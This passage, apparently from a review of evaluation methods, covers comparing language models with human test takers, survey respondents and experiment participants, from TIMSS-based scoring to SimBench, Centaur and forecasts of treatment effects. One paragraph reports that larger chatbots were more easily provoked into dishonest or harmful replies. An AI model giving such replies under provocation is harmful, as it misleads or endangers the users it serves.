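Those scales rank models against each other. To rank them against people, testers need questions that a known group of people has already answered. Nguyen, Fang and Oberski (2024), in *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed benCHmarking of Large Language Models*, used 88 published mathematics questions from TIMSS 2011, an international test of pupils in the eighth year of school. About 4,000 pupils in each of 56 countries and regions took the test. The organisers chose them by random sampling, so they represent whole populations of pupils, unlike the crowd workers who answered MMLU's questions.

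The TIMSS organisers had also published the fitted numbers for each item. For multiple-choice questions, their formula has a floor *c* for guessing:

$$P = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-1.7a(\theta-b)}}$$

The 1.7 is a historical convention that only affects the units of *a*. With *c* = 0.25 and the values from the earlier example, the chance of success is 37% instead of 27%.

Nguyen and colleagues converted the questions, including the pictures, into a form that models could read and gave them to GPT-4 with Vision and Gemini Pro Vision. They used 11 slightly different versions of the instructions and marked the answers by hand with the official rubric. Keeping the items' numbers fixed, they found the ability that best explained each model's answers under each version, then combined the 11 estimates. Because the scale was based only on pupils' answers, the result places a model within the range of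 human performance.

GPT-4 scored above the average pupil in every country. Its confidence interval didn't overlap with that of South Korea, the highest-scoring country, on percentage correct, but the two intervals did overlap on the ability scale. Nguyen and colleagues take this overlap to suggest that GPT-4's lead may not be significant. That goes a little too far, because two 95% intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is significant. But all 11 estimates came from the same 88 questions, so combining them as if they were independent would make the model's interval too narrow.

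The larger uncertainty is whether the items that are hard for pupils are also hard for a model. Long division may be trivial for a model and a simple diagram difficult, in which case the fitted numbers don't apply to it. Leaked items cause a similar distortion because they seem easier for the model than they are. PATCH still provides a much better human comparison than a few volunteers would, and it reuses an unusually expensive set of records. Few other tests qualify, though, because the questions, the pupils' results and a clear description of the population must all be public. Nguyen and colleagues knew of only two series of academic tests that met these conditions, TIMSS and its reading counterpart PIRLS, and only in certain years.

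### Predicting people's ratings of chatbots

Existing benchmark scores might also reduce the need to ask people which chatbot they prefer. Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, tested this on four sizes of Meta's Llama 2 chatbot. They paid 2,104 people to compare its replies with those of GPT-3.5 in more than 13,000 conversations. At least three people rated each pair of replies on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers then compared the average ratings with the models' scores on 160 benchmarks and parts of benchmarks.

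Most ratings rose with most scores, but five kinds didn't:

| Kind of conversation | Relation to most benchmark scores |
|---|---|
| Attempts to provoke dishonest replies | Ratings fell as scores rose |
| Attempts to provoke harmful replies | Ratings fell as scores rose |
| Safety | Ratings fell as scores rose |
| Help with language | No correlation |
| Open question answering | No correlation |

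Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to push into bad behaviour, though they also say the safety evaluations may not have been very good. Either way, a tester relying on the general pattern would have expected the larger models to get better safety ratings, but they got worse ones. Most of these old benchmarks measure capability, not propensities such as whether a chatbot resists this kind of provocation.

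Schaeffer and colleagues predicted each model's ratings using a linear formula fitted to the other three models. Most predictions came close. But four models from one family are very little data, and model size alone could explain the correlations, as in Momentè and colleagues' study of games. Two unrelated rankings of four models also have a one in 24 chance of agreeing perfectly. Schaeffer and colleagues compared 160 scores with 55 kinds of rating, so several hundred of the 8,800 pairs could agree perfectly by chance.

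The paper also interprets the correlations as reflecting three underlying dimensions. Data from four models can never show more than three, so that finding follows from the sample size. The study is a reasonable argument for collecting the same data on many unrelated models, but not for dropping human ratings.

### Why easy items carry little information

Statistics can't recover a difference between models that barely affects their answers. In the two-parameter formula, the information that an item carries about ability is

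$$I = a^2P(1-P)$$

*Enough is enough* derives this from how the estimate works. Each answer pushes the estimated ability up or down by *a* times the gap between the result (1 or 0) and the expected result *P*. The variance of that push is the item's information. If a model is almost certain to answer correctly, a correct answer hardly moves the estimate.

An item whose difficulty equals the model's ability has *P* = 0.5 and, with *a* = 1, carries 0.25 units of information. If the item's difficulty is five units below the model's ability, *P* is 0.9933 and the information is 0.0066, about 1/38 as much. The standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information, so it takes about 38 of these easy items to reduce the error as much as one item matched to the model's ability.

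| How much too easy | Chance of success | Information per item | Items needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 1 unit | 73% | 0.20 | 127 |
| 2 units | 88% | 0.10 | 238 |
| 3 units | 95% | 0.045 | 553 |
| 5 units | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 3,760 |

Items that are too hard lose information at the same rate. This is one reason Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which nearly every model scored close to zero. Highly discriminating items lose information even faster. A well-matched item with *a* = 2 provides four times as much information as one with *a* = 1, but an item with *a* = 2 that is five units too easy provides only about 1/5,500 as much as a well-matched item with the same *a*.

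Even the last column of the table is optimistic, because it assumes that items are related only through the model's ability. A model that does unexpectedly well on one geometry question will probably do well on the next, so the second question adds less information. *Enough is enough* estimated this effect for about 1,000 problems from the mathematics benchmark Omni-MATH. The average correlation between items after accounting for ability was only about 0.0008, but at that level 1,000 problems provide about as much information as 560 unrelated ones. However many problems of the same kind were added, the total could not exceed the equivalent of about 1,260 unrelated ones. The estimate is rough because it assumes that all the problems are equally informative.

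Errors in the answer key make this problem worse. Suppose two models are five and six units above the difficulty of a test with 14,000 equally hard items. They would score 99.3% and 99.8%, a difference of about 59 items. If 1% of the answer key is wrong, 140 items are affected, and the weaker model may score higher if it happens to match more of the wrong answers. Real benchmarks contain some harder items, which keep them useful for longer. But as models get stronger, the items they miss are more likely to be faulty.

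If a model got all 88 TIMSS questions right, the method would give no answer, because the ability that best explained its results would be infinite. A tester can get a finite number by assuming in advance that very high abilities are unlikely, but that assumption then determines the result.

A practical response is to weight each old test by how informative it still is. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, does this at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia with 452 public benchmarks. A benchmark's weight is the product of three numbers between 0 and 1: how widely the ten best recent models' scores differ, what share of recent models have a score, and how new those models are. As the top models' scores converge, the weight falls towards zero, so nobody has to retire the test. The drawback is that a specialised test, such as one on banking compliance, also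 gets little weight if few developers report it, however relevant it is to the bank.

A benchmark that no longer separates the best models can still be useful for comparing smaller ones. Most of the same-sized models that Yauney and colleagues compared scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. Under the two-parameter formula, an item that a model has a 35% chance of answering correctly still provides about 90% of its maximum information. A developer choosing between small, cheap models may need only a few hundred random items from an old test, provided the models haven't seen them in training.

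## Using people's recorded answers as the answer key

The pupils who set the scale for the TIMSS comparison answered questions with correct answers. Psychologists, economists and pollsters hold much larger archives of answers to questions that have no correct answer, such as whether to take a gamble or how far to trust the courts. These records can supply an answer key if testers ask a model what people chose instead of what was right. Testers don't have to write the questions or recruit the respondents, and pollsters publish new results every week.

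### From psychology experiments to model tests

*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, a 2023 paper by the cognitive scientists Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz, helped start this line of work by treating the model as a participant in classic experiments. In one, people read about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate. Many judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. GPT-3 made the same mistake, but the experiment was probably in its training data, and small changes to problems of this type could cause it to make serious errors. In a game of choosing between slot machines, it won more than people did but showed no sign of a common human strategy of trying the less familiar machine to learn about it.

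In 2024, Binz, Schulz and two colleagues turned the approach into a benchmark called CogBench, with ten measures of behaviour from seven experiments. In one experiment, the player pumps up a virtual balloon, earning money with each pump but losing the money if the balloon bursts. The number of pumps measures the player's willingness to take risks.

Researchers began using opinion polls as answer keys at about the same time. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from the Pew Research Center's US polls and compared models' answers with those of different groups of Americans. The models' answers differed from the groups' answers about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change.

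### Answering like people and predicting people

These early tests mostly measured a model's propensity to answer as people do. Predicting people's answers is a separate capability, since a model might always choose the safe option and still correctly predict that 30% of people would gamble.

Hu and colleagues, who built SimBench, told models to act as a group, such as US crowd workers, and measured their forecasts in two ways. They either put the question to the model and recorded the probability it gave to each option, or asked it what percentage of the group would choose each option. For every model that had been through post-training, the stated percentages were much more accurate. The probabilities often did far worse than a guess that every option was equally popular. These models can evidently predict people's disagreements better than their own answers suggest, so a tester who measured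 only their answers would underestimate that ability. But the tester would learn little about how the models behave from their forecasts alone.

### How Hu and colleagues assembled SimBench

SimBench tests prediction. To build it, Hu and colleagues searched social science archives and the data behind well-known papers for datasets with many participants, a licence that allowed redistribution, self-contained questions, fixed answer options, and wording in English or a validated translation. These rules excluded a lot of good material. Licences ruled out the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, and the World Risk Poll didn't provide its raw question wording. Project Implicit was left out because it measures reaction times, which are hard to reproduce in a language model.

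The remaining 20 datasets cover more than 130 countries and several kinds of behaviour. People chose between gambles, described their own personalities, rated jokes and answered factual questions. To put the datasets in a common format, the team sorted continuous ratings into bins and, where necessary, weighted the answers to make the sample resemble the population.

This produced almost 11 million combinations of question and group, far too many to run. The main test set has 7,167 items, with at most 500 from any dataset, and each item is about a dataset's whole sample. A second set has 6,343 items about narrower groups, such as people aged 30 to 49, and uses the questions on which the groups differed most.

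An answer key built from people's recorded answers contains sampling error. Most of the datasets had a minimum group size of 100 or 300, but for two of them it was only ten. If 60% of a population would choose an option and testers have answers from ten people, the standard error of the recorded share is about 15 percentage points, so even a perfect forecast could look wrong.

### How SimBench scores a forecast

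The first version of SimBench compared a model's error with that of an even guess:

$$S = 100 \times \frac{E_U - E_Q}{E_U}, \qquad E_Q = \sum_k |P_k - Q_k|, \qquad E_U = \sum_k |P_k - U_k|$$

Here *P* is the share of people who chose each option, *Q* is the model's forecast, and *U* is an even guess, which gives every option the same share. *E*<sub>Q</sub> and *E*<sub>U</sub> are the total errors of the forecast and the even guess. A perfect forecast scores 100 and an even guess scores 0.

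Suppose 80% of people chose A and 20% chose B. The even guess of 50/50 is wrong by 30 points on each option. A forecast of 65/35 is wrong by 15 points on each, so it scores 50. A forecast of 100/0 is wrong by 20 points on each, so it scores 33, although it correctly ranks A first.

Suppose people split 55/45. The even guess is wrong by only 5 points on each option, so a forecast of 65/35, which is wrong by 10, scores −100. The forecast is closer to the truth than in the first example, but its score is 150 points lower. If people split exactly 50/50, the formula divides by zero.

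Hu and colleagues fixed this in the final version by dividing by the average error of an even guess over the whole dataset. The table uses the average for the main test set, where an even guess puts 33.5% of people on the wrong option.

| People's answers | Forecast | First formula | Final formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | 65/35 | 50 | 55 |
| 80/20 | 100/0 | 33 | 40 |
| 80/20 | 50/50 | 0 | 10 |
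| 55/45 | 65/35 | −100 | 70 |
| 55/45 | 50/50 | 0 | 85 |

The final formula is much more stable. An even guess now scores 0 only on average over a dataset, so the score for a single item is harder to interpret.

Neither formula accounts for the order of the options, so if everyone answered "agree", a forecast of "strongly agree" scores as badly as one of "strongly disagree". Both can also give a better score to a forecast with the wrong winner. If people split 52/48, a forecast of 49/51 has a smaller error than one of 60/40, even though only the 60/40 forecast has the correct majority. *RADIUS* (2026), a set of measures for simulated surveys, reports that this happens often, and it scores the ranking of the options separately. The ranking also needs checking when the goal is to learn which policy most people prefer.

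### What the scores show

The best of the 45 models was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with a score of 40.8. On average, its forecasts put 19% of people on the wrong option, compared with 35% for an even guess. Most of the other models scored below 20, and ten did worse than the even guess. The score doesn't show in which direction forecasts were wrong, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score doesn't support Hu and colleagues' interpretation that its forecasts were closer to an even split than to people's answers. For example, if people split 80/20, a forecast of 98/2 scores 40 under the first formula but is much closer to people's answers than to an even split.

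Larger models generally did better. The post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 scored −0.2 with 8 billion weights, 16.6 with 70 billion and 28.4 with 405 billion. Extra reasoning before the answer made almost no difference, raising o4-mini's score by about one point and lowering Claude's by about one.

Instruction tuning, the post-training that turns a base model into an assistant, improved forecasts by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed, but made them worse where people were most divided. On questions with two options, it helped only when the split was more lopsided than roughly 76/24. This is probably because the training rewards a single best response, which makes the model too confident that everyone will give the same answer. According to the team's statistical breakdown, the loss of variety lowered scores by 1.7 points on average, while other effects, probably including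 better instruction-following, raised them by 6.5.

Scores also varied widely between datasets:

| Dataset | What people did | Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score |
|---|---|---|
| DICES | Judged the safety of chatbot conversations | 78.0 |
| OpinionQA | Answered US opinion polls | 67.2 |
| WisdomOfCrowds | Answered factual questions | 56.8 |
| Afrobarometer | Answered surveys in African countries | 47.8 |
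| Choices13k | Chose between gambles | 5.5 |
| OSPsychMACH | Rated themselves on a test of manipulativeness | −9.2 |
| Jester | Rated jokes | −19.2 |
| MoralMachine | Decided whom a self-driving car should spare | −38.2 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that models are better at predicting what people say than what they choose. The score exaggerates this difference. In the paper's regression, which adjusts for the model and for how evenly people split, the raw error was about 10 points lower on the gambles in Choices13k than on the Afrobarometer survey. An even guess must already have been good on many of the gambles, so it was hard to beat. Models may score low on manipulativeness for another reason, which is that training them to be pleasant makes them less likely to predict unpleasant answers.

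Models also did worse on narrower groups. Scores fell by 9.9 points when the prompt said how religious the group was, but by only 1.2 when it gave the group's gender. The team chose questions on which groups differed most, so these drops are probably larger than they would be with typical survey questions.

### Newer models and newer polls

The models tested in SimBench are now well behind the best. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on 961 questions from seven survey programmes, six of which are also in SimBench.

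They measure a forecast by the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would be equally accurate on average:

$$r = \frac{V}{G}, \qquad V = \sum_k \theta_k(1-\theta_k)$$

where *θ*<sub>k</sub> is the true share choosing option *k*, *G* is the forecast's squared error, and both *V* and *G* are averages over many questions. On a question that splits people 60/40, *V* is 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48. A forecast of 70/30 has a squared error of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, so it is worth 24 respondents. This is easier to interpret than a SimBench score, because anyone can picture a poll of 24 people.

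Claude Fable 5.2 did best and was worth 23 respondents, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 21. Open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters were worth 6 to 8. Guessing an even split across the answers was worth 4, and copying another population's answer to the same question was worth 10, more than any of the open models.

These figures allow a rough comparison with SimBench. Typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of respondents, so Claude Fable 5.2's error was about √(4/23), or 42%, of the even guess's, a reduction of about 58%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score on the six shared programmes was 44, meaning a reduction of about 44%. The questions and the measure of error differ, but the comparison suggests real though modest progress in almost two years.

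Some of that progress may come from memorised survey results. On 21 questions from the General Social Survey, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents, compared with 13 to 79 on the other six programmes. Hu and colleagues argued that leaks were unlikely to affect SimBench much, partly because archives store the data in specialised file formats, but widely discussed results can reach a model in other ways.

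To avoid the problem, Bang and colleagues collected 250 questions from polls that nine pollsters conducted between 1 October and 6 November 2026, after all the models were trained. The models ranked almost exactly as before and were worth 7 to 49 respondents. The higher values probably reflect geography, since the new polls came mainly from the United States and Western Europe, where every model did better.

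These polls are the best argument for using recorded answers as a reusable source of tests. In about five weeks, pollsters produced an answer key that no model had seen, at no cost to the testers. Models also still score far below the maximum on this test. A perfect forecast, scored against a poll of 1,000 people, would appear to be worth about 1,000 respondents, because its only measured error would come from the poll's own sampling error.

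Even on a new poll, a model could do well by remembering old results. For 44 questions that one poll repeated within five weeks, copying the earlier result was as accurate as surveying 286 people, while the models on their own were as accurate as surveying 18 to 86. Questions that pollsters haven't asked before are therefore a better test of insight.

Accuracy also depends on what the prompt includes. On questions from a weekly US poll, Claude Fable 5.2's forecasts were as accurate as a sample of 31 respondents, or 50 when the prompt included the real results for half of that week's questions. Averages also hide some large mistakes, since the worst tenth of its forecasts on the older surveys accounted for half of its squared error. A second model is a poor check on such mistakes, because when the best model was wrong by more than five points, the second-best was wrong in the same direction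 93% of the time.

### Psych-101 and Centaur

Surveys mostly record single answers, but psychology experiments often record a series of choices by the same person. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) collected such records from 160 experiments into Psych-101, a dataset of more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. Most of the preparation was rewriting each experiment as text, so that a language model could read the instructions and the person's earlier choices and predict the next one.

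The team then trained Llama 3.1 70B on these records to produce a model called Centaur. They trained it to predict only the words that stood for participants' choices, not the instructions. Training took about five days on a single chip.

To test Centaur, the team held back a tenth of the participants in each experiment. The score was the average negative log-likelihood:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(\text{choice}_i)$$

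where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the option the person chose. Lower is better, and guessing between two options gives 0.69. Centaur scored 0.44, ordinary Llama 0.58, and the specialised models that psychologists had developed for particular experiments 0.56. In more familiar terms, Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% and 57% for the others.

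Centaur also did better than Llama on experiments that weren't in its training data. One was a familiar learning game with a new story, in which players travelled by magic carpet instead of spaceship. Another added a third slot machine to a game that had only two in Psych-101. These results show that Centaur learned more than the habits of participants in particular experiments.

Centaur's advantage was smaller on SimBench, a broader test, where it scored 8.5, well above the base model's 1.2 but below the 16.6 of the ordinary post-trained version of Llama. The comparison with the post-trained model isn't entirely fair to Centaur, because Hu and colleagues took Centaur's forecasts from token probabilities but asked the post-trained model to state percentages.

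Critics object more to the claim that Centaur is a model of human *cognition* than to these results. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because Centaur proposes no mechanism for how people think. The same training method could fit data on any behaviour, including non-human behaviour.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) suggests comparing how closely a model's outputs match people's with how closely its workings match theories of human learning. If the outputs match much better than the workings do, the model is only imitating behaviour. The paper also notes that one of the learning games has no objectively correct choices, so there is no human score to compare with Centaur's. The comparison had to use a learning formula fitted to people's choices instead.

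*On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers get better evidence by stating in advance which feature of the model's output corresponds to which human measure, and by concentrating on the conditions where rival theories make different predictions. A close overall fit can hide a failure on the comparison that an experiment was designed to make. The paper also recommends comparing several models to find out which features produce the match.

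These criticisms are convincing for psychology but matter less for testing. If testers only want to know whether a model can forecast people's choices, they can check its accuracy without knowing how it makes the forecasts. The process matters when they assume that the accuracy will carry over to new situations, because a model that relies on different cues than people do may fail where those cues change. Binz and colleagues used the right check, which was to try the model on new experiments, but their results cover only situations similar to the ones they tried.

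### Predicting individuals and populations

A model can predict individuals' answers fairly well and still describe the population badly. Suppose 60% of people choose A and 40% choose B, and the model has no information that distinguishes one person from another. If it predicts A for everyone, it is right 60% of the time, but its simulated population is unanimous. If it predicts A for a random 60% of people and B for the rest, the simulated population matches the real split, but the model is right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

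*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measures both kinds of accuracy, testing 20 models on 12 tasks. It reuses records of economic games and a personality questionnaire, along with some tests of knowledge. For populations, it uses a distance that accounts for the order of the options, which avoids one weakness of SimBench's score.

| Model | Rank on individuals | Rank on populations | Spread of predictions, as share of people's | Economics contest |
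|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 3 | 53% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 1 | 70% | 95.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 9 | 54% | 95.6% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 4 | 11 | 63% | 94.8% |
| Centaur | 18 | 2 | 93% | 37.7% |

The general-purpose models in the table made people look too similar. Centaur reproduced almost all of the real variety but was poor at predicting what each person would do. This is the trade-off in the example above, although Gemini 3.1 Pro did well at both.

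Individuals remain hard to predict. Given only a person's demographic details, the best model predicted 32.4% of their questionnaire answers on a five-point scale, where blind guessing would get 20%. Given all of the person's other answers, the best model reached 49.0%. These tasks have no human baseline, and nobody knows how predictable people are, so 49% could be close to the limit or far below it.

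### Predicting users from their behaviour logs

Records from a commercial app contain much more about each person. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark called OmniBehavior from the logs of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. It covers three months of activity by 200 users in late 2025, as they watched videos, searched, shopped and talked to customer service. The average log contains 8,143 actions.

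In each of 6,000 tasks, the model receives a user's profile and past behaviour, plus a new situation, such as a video. It predicts whether the user will like or share the video, how long they will watch it, or what they will write to customer service.

Most people ignore most of what they see, so plain accuracy would be misleading. If a user likes 5% of videos, a model that always predicts "no" is right 95% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore used the F1 score for yes-or-no actions:

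$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of predicted likes that were real, and recall is the share of real likes that the model predicted. A model that always predicts "no" has a recall of 0.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, with 44.55 out of 100 overall. Three people with engineering degrees, who could search the same logs, averaged 56.11 on a sample of the tasks, which shows that the logs contain information the models missed. This human baseline measures how well strangers can predict a user, and Chen and colleagues don't regard it as an upper limit. Models released since then may have closed the gap.

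The logs helped the models. In one check, Qwen3-235B had to tell actions that users took from actions they didn't, where guessing scores 0.5. It scored 0.67 with the user's own history, 0.52 with no history and 0.49 with someone else's, so it was using information about the individual and not just general knowledge of how people behave online.

The models tended to predict too many likes, clicks and purchases, and to make customers more polite than they really were. They also made users too similar to one another. In the real logs, one user's behaviour varied 0.29 times as much across occasions as behaviour varied between users, but in the simulated logs the ratio was 0.7 to 0.87. The true difference in politeness is probably larger than measured, because the team had removed hate speech and other harmful content from the real records.

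Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the customer service messages, so the Claude models may have had an advantage on that part of the test. The team grouped users by behaviour and picked the most typical member of each group, which gives good variety but doesn't represent Kuaishou's users in their true proportions. Repeating the exercise with another platform's logs would require that company's cooperation, so such logs are harder to reuse than published polls.

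### A separate skill or general ability?

Across eight models, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with MMLU-Pro scores. This could mean that SimBench is valid, since predicting people should require broad knowledge of the world, or that it is redundant, since a tester could run MMLU-Pro instead.

Eight models are too few to settle this, since the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.69 to 0.99. Hu and colleagues contrast it with a weaker correlation of 0.48 for competition mathematics, but the interval for that one runs from roughly −0.34 to 0.88, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The eight models also differed greatly in size, which alone can make scores on two tests correlate.

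Models trained on human data provide better evidence. In BehaviorBench, Centaur got only 37.7% on the economics contest but came second on populations, while GPT 5.6 Sol got 94.8% and came eleventh. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model called Chiron on questionnaires, personal writing and experiments. It predicted individuals' answers with an average accuracy of 0.504 across 29 areas, compared with 0.393 to 0.418 for leading general-purpose models. Chiron had an advantage because it had trained on other people's answers in most of these areas, but Ye and colleagues report that it also did better in areas kept out of its training for this task.

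These results from specialised training show that the ability to predict people is at least partly separate from general ability. But developers of ordinary chatbots don't usually train for it directly, so among those models it mostly varies with their other abilities. SimBench's overall score therefore adds little to a ranking of general-purpose models. It is more useful for evaluating models trained on human data, and the scores on individual datasets can reveal specific weaknesses that MMLU-Pro would miss, such as poor forecasts of unpleasant attitudes.

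### Are people a good yardstick?

The most obvious objection is that people's answers are often wrong. SimBench includes factual questions that many participants got wrong, so a model that answered them correctly would look unlike people. This is a serious problem if testers treat resemblance to people as a measure of quality, but not if they are testing how well the model predicts people's answers, including the mistakes. A teacher or an economist may need a model that can predict those mistakes.

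A game in BehaviorBench shows why the two can conflict. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. If everyone reasons perfectly, they all choose 0. Real players don't, so someone who chooses 0 will usually lose. If the average is 30, for example, the best choice is 20. To win, a model has to know how people play. The best models won 17% of their sessions against recorded human players. That result is hard to judge without knowing the group sizes, since a random player in a group of six would win about as often.

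The objection is stronger when testers study a model's own propensities. Most users would be better off with a chatbot that is less manipulative than the average person, so a mismatch with people can be a good result. Human answers are then useful for comparison. They can show, for instance, that a model takes more risks than most people, but someone still has to decide whether that is a fault.

Recorded answers can also be unreliable evidence about people in general, because some published findings don't hold up when other researchers repeat the study. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) therefore scores models only on 45 hypotheses, from 12 studies, that follow-up research supports. Checking for that support takes extra work, but far less than running the studies again.

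Skewed samples are harder to correct. Only eight of SimBench's 20 datasets used representative sampling, and several relied on US crowd workers or on visitors to a website. Five English-speaking countries supply 27.9% of the data, a smaller share than in much of psychology, but all the questions are in English, even those that people originally answered in another language.

Hu and colleagues reduce the problem by naming the group in the prompt. A model asked about "Amazon Mechanical Turk workers from the United States" has a fair chance of predicting their answers, and the answer key is valid for that group. But the tester can't treat the average score as a measure of how well the model understands people in general. Bang and colleagues found that even their best model was only as informative as 13 to 17 respondents on Afrobarometer, Latinobarómetro and a collection of international polls.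 A test made mostly of American and European polls would have missed that weakness, so testers should report scores by region as well as the average.

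## Asking models to predict results they cannot have seen

A model can forecast a new opinion poll fairly well by repeating last month's figures, but an experiment usually gives it less to copy. Researchers typically give some people a treatment, such as a cash grant or a persuasive message, and compare them with a control group that didn't get it. The difference between the groups is the treatment effect, which nobody knows until the study is finished. If the result comes out after a model's training cutoff, the model has to predict it from the study's description and general knowledge of people and similar experiments.

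The tester starts with something written before the result existed, such as a study plan or an open question on a forecasting site, and turns it into a question with a definite answer. The model answers without seeing the result, and the tester scores the answer against the result. Other people have already produced the answer key, which may have taken years of fieldwork.

### Simulating the participants

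*Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence from a single large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts of the study's effects had a correlation of 0.89 with the measured effects, about the same as the pooled forecasts of 119 experts (0.87). GPT-3.5's correlation was only 0.07.

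*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, extended this to 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. The final version, published in *Nature* in 2026 with Ashokkumar as lead author, covers 469 treatment effects and 119,330 participants. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate how a representative sample would answer after seeing the material from each version of an experiment, then compared the average answers. For example, if simulated support for a policy averaged 3.4 out of 5 after a persuasive message and 3.1 without it, the predicted effect was 0.3.

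In the working paper, the predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects, at least as well as human forecasts did. For studies that had not been published or posted online by GPT-4's training cutoff, the correlation was 0.90, and it remained high in the *Nature* version. GPT-4 could hardly have remembered those results. It may have drawn on similar studies in its training data, but human experts also draw on similar studies when they make forecasts.

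However, GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects, which a correlation doesn't penalise. Suppose every prediction is exactly *k* times the true effect *τ*. The correlation is then a perfect 1, but each prediction is wrong by (*k* − 1)*τ*, while someone who always predicts zero is wrong by *τ*. The ratio of their squared errors is

$$\frac{(k-1)^2\tau^2}{\tau^2} = (k-1)^2$$

so predictions that are twice too large are no better than always predicting zero, and predictions that are three times too large have four times the squared error. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, cite earlier findings that language models overestimate effects by a factor of 2 to 10. If the factor is stable, researchers can estimate it from old experiments and divide by it. Uncorrected forecasts may still help someone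 choose which of ten messages to try first, but they can't show whether the best message is worth its cost.

The *Nature* paper also covers 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many treatments at once. The correlations were lower for these effects, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. They may be lower partly because the treatments in a megastudy often have the same goal, so their effects are similar and hard to rank.

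Experiments also stop being unseen once someone trains a model on them. Kolluri and colleagues converted 210 experiments from a public archive into a training set of 2.9 million individual answers. Models trained on part of it predicted people's answers better, even in experiments the team had left out. But none of the 210 can be an unseen test for a later model trained on the full set.

Tests on published experiments are much weaker evidence, because the model may have read the results. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to simulate small groups making foreign-policy decisions and compared them with human groups from a study published in 2022. The treatment effects pointed in the same direction in five of six comparisons, but chance alone would produce at least five matches 11% of the time. GPT-4o may also have read the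 2022 study, and one task was a version of a famous experiment in which people choose differently depending on whether the options mention lives saved or lives lost. The match is some evidence that simulated groups can reproduce known findings, but little evidence that they can predict new ones.

### Accurate answers and accurate effects

SimBench and similar tests check whether a model predicts people's answers. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, argue that doing well on such tests doesn't show that a model can predict how a treatment would change those answers, because a treatment effect is a difference between two averages.

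Suppose average support for a policy is 60 out of 100 in the control group and 65 in the treated group, an effect of 5 points. A simulation that gives 62 for both groups is off by only 2 and 3 points, but it shows no effect. A simulation that gives 45 and 50 is off by 15 points in both groups, but it gets the effect exactly right because the errors cancel.

To test whether this happens in practice, Li and Ji used an experiment on climate attitudes with 59,508 participants in 62 countries and 11 treatments. Three models received each participant's profile and predicted the person's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and environmental action, all on 100-point scales. Their predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points on average, compared with 23 to 24 points for two simple regressions that had the advantage of learning from people's real answers. But the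 models' estimates of the treatment effects were off by about 9 points, about twice the regressions' 4.3 to 4.4. Across countries, accuracy on individual answers was almost unrelated to accuracy on treatment effects, with a rank correlation of 0.10.

Choosing a prompt by how well it predicted answers usually made the predicted effects less accurate. Showing the models examples from similar people gave the most accurate answers but increased the error in the effects in eight of nine cases. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of environmental action, that error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A prompt based on a psychological theory of values and norms reduced the error in eight of nine cases, but a tester who looked only at the answers would usually have rejected it.

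One cause seems to be that the models overstated how consistently people act on their beliefs. Among the participants, the correlation between believing in climate change and taking environmental action was 0.11. In one model's simulations it was 0.39, and it rose to 0.75 with the theory-based prompt.

The three models in these experiments (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) were small and are now old, so the size of their errors is a poor guide to what the best models can do. But testing whether any model can predict effects requires scoring its predicted effects directly. Hewitt and colleagues did this, so their work is consistent with this point.

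### Turning study plans into questions

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) asked current models to predict each experiment's effect directly instead of simulating its participants. The questions came from plans that researchers had registered publicly before reporting their results, mostly in the American Economic Association's registry of randomised trials. The study used only experiments whose first known public results appeared in 2026.

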